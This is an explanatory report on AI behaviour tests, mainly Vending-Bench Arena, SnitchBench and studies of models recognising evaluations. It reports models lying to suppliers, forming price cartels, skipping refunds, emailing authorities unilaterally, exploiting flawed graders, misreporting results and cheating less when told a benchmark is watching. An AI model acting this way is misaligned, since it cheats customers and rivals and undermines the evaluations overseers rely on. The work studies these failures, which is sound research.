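Opus 4.8 behaved well, but the reasons it gave were less encouraging. It tended to turn down collusion because colluding might break the simulation's rules and lead to a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about integrity. A model that behaves well only to avoid a penalty might behave worse when it doesn't expect one.

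Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that some of the earlier misbehaviour had returned. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 started price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did.

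Because five runs are so few, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations it uses internally. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 10% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). The emails also support a difference between the models. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but its emails were also more than twice as likely to contain an attempt at coordination.

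Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered a pricing agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization". At other times it reasoned that skipping a refund was fine because the customers weren't real. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids whatever is easiest to detect, and warns against drawing strong conclusions from one evaluation.

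### Two accounts of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Opus 5* on 24 July 2026. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news site, Anthropic said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models. Within a week, reports had appeared about the model's conduct in the Vending-Bench Arena.

Opus 5 played six games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The models knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games. It also invented bids from rival suppliers and broke 11 truces with other agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

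The models could report one another to the management, but every report got an automatic reply that it "may or may not be acted upon", and no action followed. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests carried no clear penalty. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds across the six games. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still finished first, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000. The refunds weren't much of a handicap for GPT-5.6 Sol, since they came to about $109 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance.

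(TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) give Opus 5's balance in this competition as $11,182. That is its average from playing alone.)

GPT-5.6 Sol also misbehaved. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), when all three machines were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, it persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15 and then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Counting broken truces as misconduct is difficult because breaking a promise is dishonest, but keeping this one would have meant fixing prices at the customers' expense. A tally that includes both cartels and broken cartels penalises a model either way, and people could reasonably disagree about which is worse.

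Anthropic's result and Andon Labs' may not contradict each other. Forming a cartel and ignoring a customer aren't deception, so a model could do both and still get a low score for deceiving people. The invented bids are deception, though, and on that point the two results are harder to reconcile.

Standard evaluations could miss narrow misbehaviour because they average results across many scenarios. Anthropic's automated audit, for example, covers thousands of simulated scenarios. If an audit had 2,000 scenarios and 20 of them offered a commercial reason to lie, a model that lied in all 20 and nowhere else would have a deception rate of 1%. A second model that told small lies in 2% of scenarios of every kind would look worse overall, but a company choosing a model to negotiate with its suppliers should probably prefer the second one.

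The length of a test also matters. Over a simulated year, a model repeatedly faces the same incentive to misbehave, learns that nobody punishes it, and can record this in its notes. A short scenario tests only the first encounter. The audit better measures how often a model deceives people across a wide range of situations, while Vending-Bench better shows what a model does in one commercial situation when profit is the only goal and nobody intervenes.

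### Opus 5.5 stops colluding but keeps lying

By September the two kinds of test partly agreed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on the company's behavioural audit and was much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits people gave it. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published two days later, reported that Opus 5.5 had considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and had never colluded.

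Opus 5 formed cartels in all six of its Arena games, and Opus 5.5 formed none in four. A difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 200 times, so this evidence is much stronger than the comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. But the opponents had also changed. Opus 5.5 played GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, neither of which colluded, so it may have had fewer offers to turn down. Its thirty refusals suggest that it had some chances to collude, at least by its own account.

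Opus 5.5 went on refusing refunds and lying to suppliers. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts for months, though it had used that distributor for about three weeks. In another, its supplier refused it a discount, and it then told a new supplier that it was already paying the discounted price. The new supplier matched that price.

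Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. This rule separates dishonesty from bad memory, which a simple fact-check would not do. It probably misses some lies, because a model can exaggerate deliberately without saying so in its reasoning.

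GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

| Model | Average balance, playing alone | Conduct Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, didn't collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, cartels in every Arena game |
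| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, didn't collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, rejected collusion |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Accurate about prices, never accepted collusion |

The leaderboard balances don't show which models lied. The most honest models finished at both the top and the bottom, so lying isn't necessary for winning. Conduct didn't steadily improve or decline across the sequence of Claude models. It improved with Opus 4.8, worsened with Fable 5 and Opus 5, and partly recovered with Opus 5.5.

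A run of these tests costs $476 in usage fees with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so six runs with Astra cost nearly $5,000. A hobbyist couldn't easily repeat them, and outsiders therefore depend a good deal on which excerpts Andon Labs chooses to publish. An excerpt is enough to prove that a model lied, but to compare two models a reader needs a rate, such as lies per negotiation.

### SnitchBench

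In 2025, one developer made a much cheaper test of behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which described the company's tests of the model before release, had reported that the model sometimes took drastic action when it came across serious wrongdoing by its users. Given suitable tools and a prompt encouraging bold action, it might email the police or the press.

Many people thought this was peculiar to Claude. Theo Browne, a software developer, wrote SnitchBench to test whether other companies' models did the same. Each model reads internal documents suggesting that a fictional health-care company is hiding safety problems in a drug trial, and can send messages. The test counts how often the model contacts the authorities or the media. Browne used one prompt that encouraged bold action and a milder one, because the system card had suggested that such wording mattered. Willison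 repeated the experiment with his own software and found that a DeepSeek model would report the company too.

Anthropic first found the behaviour that SnitchBench tests for in its own evaluation, and published the finding. But a developer's system card covers only that developer's models, and rivals had no particular reason to run the same test on theirs. An outsider could do so within days for little money. Small tests of behaviour may be most useful for checking whether a finding about one model applies to all the others.

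People also disagree about whether snitching is misbehaviour. Some would want an AI model to report a company that was endangering patients, while others would be horrified if it misread a spreadsheet and sent their files to a journalist. A sensible model would presumably report only some things, and only to some people, so the best score on SnitchBench is somewhere between 0% and 100%.

### What a strange scenario proves

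Fabien Roger's 2025 essay *What can be learned from scary demos?* uses snitching as its example, but the question in its title also applies to Vending-Bench. Everybody can agree that these tests show what a model can do in some situation, but people disagree about how much they reveal about ordinary use.

Sceptics point out that the designers built the situations to bring out bad behaviour. A prompt that says "act boldly", documents full of flagrant fraud and an email tool leave the model little else to do. Telling a model to do whatever it takes to make money has a similar effect. Deceiving people within a game also isn't normally a vice. Bluffing at poker doesn't suggest that a player cheats on their taxes, and a model that knows its vending machine is imaginary may likewise be deceiving people only as part of a game.

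One good reply is that companies do give agents commercial targets, and an agent that buys stock for a shop will have the same reason to invent a rival quote as Opus 5.5 had. Another is that the game defence works only if the model can reliably tell a game from reality. Otherwise it will sooner or later treat a real supplier as a character in a simulation. Some people go further and argue that an honest model wouldn't lie even in a game.

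Fable 5's refusal to commit insurance fraud is also hard for the sceptics to explain. If it was treating the simulation as though nothing in it counted, it had no reason to refuse. Its behaviour looks more like rule-following with some strange gaps than like playing a game. Opus 5 showed a similar gap. It recognised at one point that price-fixing could break US competition law, but later proposed much the same thing in a different form.

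To estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, a tester would also need to know how often situations like the simulated one come up, which Andon Labs can't learn from a simulation. Its real machines are a better source. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven of them, run by six language models, with over 500 human users and monitoring for scams, deception and power-seeking. If a model lies to simulated suppliers but not to real ones under the same instructions, the sceptics are largely right about that model. There is already some evidence of misbehaviour outside of tests. The Next Web mentions OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had broken its restrictions during internal use.

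A tester can also learn more by changing the scenario one step at a time. They could remove the encouragement to be bold, then make the evidence of fraud less obvious, then give the model an internal compliance office to write to. If the snitching stops at the first change, it was mostly obedience to the prompt, but if it continues through all three, it is a much more general tendency. For Vending-Bench, the obvious change is to tell the model to obey the law and be honest. TechRepublic mentions a test called the Manager Coercion Benchmark in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested, so a similar instruction would probably help here, and any lies that remained would be much harder to excuse.

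### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, may not change its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. Awareness would not be a problem in an invariant model. Anthropic asks for this invariance in the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

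Models have become more aware of when they are being tested. When the safety lab Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" (situations built to tempt a model into misbehaving), according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Developers can't easily remove this awareness by filtering training data. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, a speaker describes removing every example that mentioned being tested from a model's early training material. The model's awareness still rose over a short period of further training.

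Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the Vending-Bench paper during a run in November 2026. A model that remembers the paper doesn't have the answers, such as which supplier will cheat it in a given run, but it can know that the customers are imaginary, that the year will end and that people will read the messages.

It's hard to predict whether a model will behave better or worse when it believes it is in a simulation. Fable 5 justified not paying its customers by saying they weren't real, so the belief seems to have made it behave worse. Opus 4.8 sometimes avoided collusion because the simulation might punish it, so a similar belief made it behave better. Such beliefs could therefore cause a test to overstate one model's misbehaviour and understate another's.

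The clearest measurement of the effect comes from a small experiment by a researcher at Goodhart Labs, which is building a benchmark of cheating by AI agents. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot task on which Claude models often take a forbidden shortcut, and added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

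| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths but made little difference to Fable 5.1's. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Of several lines from an earlier study, peralice chose this one because it seemed the most telling. The post's original title called the model "very, very paranoid", but peralice changed it after a reader questioned that description.

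The line tells the model that its behaviour is being measured, which may also hint that it should behave well. Fable 5.2 might just be better than its predecessor at taking such hints. A further run could separate this explanation from test awareness by using two versions of the prompt. One would ask the model to follow the rules without mentioning a test, and the other would say that the task belongs to a benchmark of speed. If only the first reduced cheating, the effect would have more to do with instructions than with awareness.

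peralice's other results make awareness seem more likely, though. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across the whole Goodhart Labs benchmark, and hardly at all in most of its environments. The next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. peralice briefly wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. Then peralice looked at the runs that the grader had marked as cheating, which at first seemed to be errors by the grader, and found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

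As a check, peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on an ordinary programming task from Terminal-Bench whose marking was unintentionally flawed, and the model exploited the flaws. Across peralice's comparisons, Fable 5.2 seemed to lie and exploit weak marking about as much as Opus 5.5 did. It differed mainly in how it behaved in environments it could recognise as tests of behaviour.

### What this does to published results

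Suppose a model believes it is being tested in a share w of its test runs. If it misbehaves at a rate t when it believes this and at a rate o when it doesn't, the published figure will be

measured rate = w·t + (1 − w)·o

Anthropic has published a measure similar to w for its own audit. Investigators examine each transcript using tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge rates how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. cheema reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10, the level at which the awareness affects what the model does, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

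Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, so the two sets of numbers can be combined in the formula as a rough illustration. With w at 43%, t at 7% and o at 34%, the measured rate is about 22%, although the model would misbehave 34% of the time when it wasn't thinking about tests. The 34% may itself be too low, because it comes from a honeypot that Fable 5.2 may sometimes have recognised without being told.

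The formula requires t and o, but cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how far awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In the earlier comparison, Opus 5.5 got the best audit scores of any model at the time, but its awareness of the test had influenced a choice in more than a third of the transcripts. Those choices may have been harmless, but without an estimate of the effect, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

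Small behaviour tests have the same problem, and outside testers have fewer ways to detect it because they usually can't read a closed model's internal states. They can still run each scenario with and without a line that reveals the test, as peralice did, and publish both rates. Similar rates make the result easier to trust, though a model that recognised the test without being told would also produce them. A large gap suggests that the lower rate is a poor guide to ordinary behaviour.

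Keeping a scenario private would stop a model from recalling a paper about it, but Muse Spark could label a scenario a honeypot without having seen it before. These scenarios have a recognisable style, with a temptation placed conveniently within reach. As people publish more about Vending-Bench cartels or SnitchBench emails, future models will also learn more about what such tests measure.

Ordinary tests of ability may therefore be a better place to look for misbehaviour than tests designed to provoke it. AISI's cheating rates came from hacking tasks, and Fable 5.2 exploited an accidental flaw in a programming task. Community benchmarks include thousands of tasks that nobody wrote as a trap, and some are bound to have careless marking that a model could exploit. On a platform that keeps the full outputs, as Kaggle does, someone could search them for rule-breaking and false reports without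 writing new scenarios. Because a model that cheats well gets full marks, the search would have to cover successful runs as well as failures.
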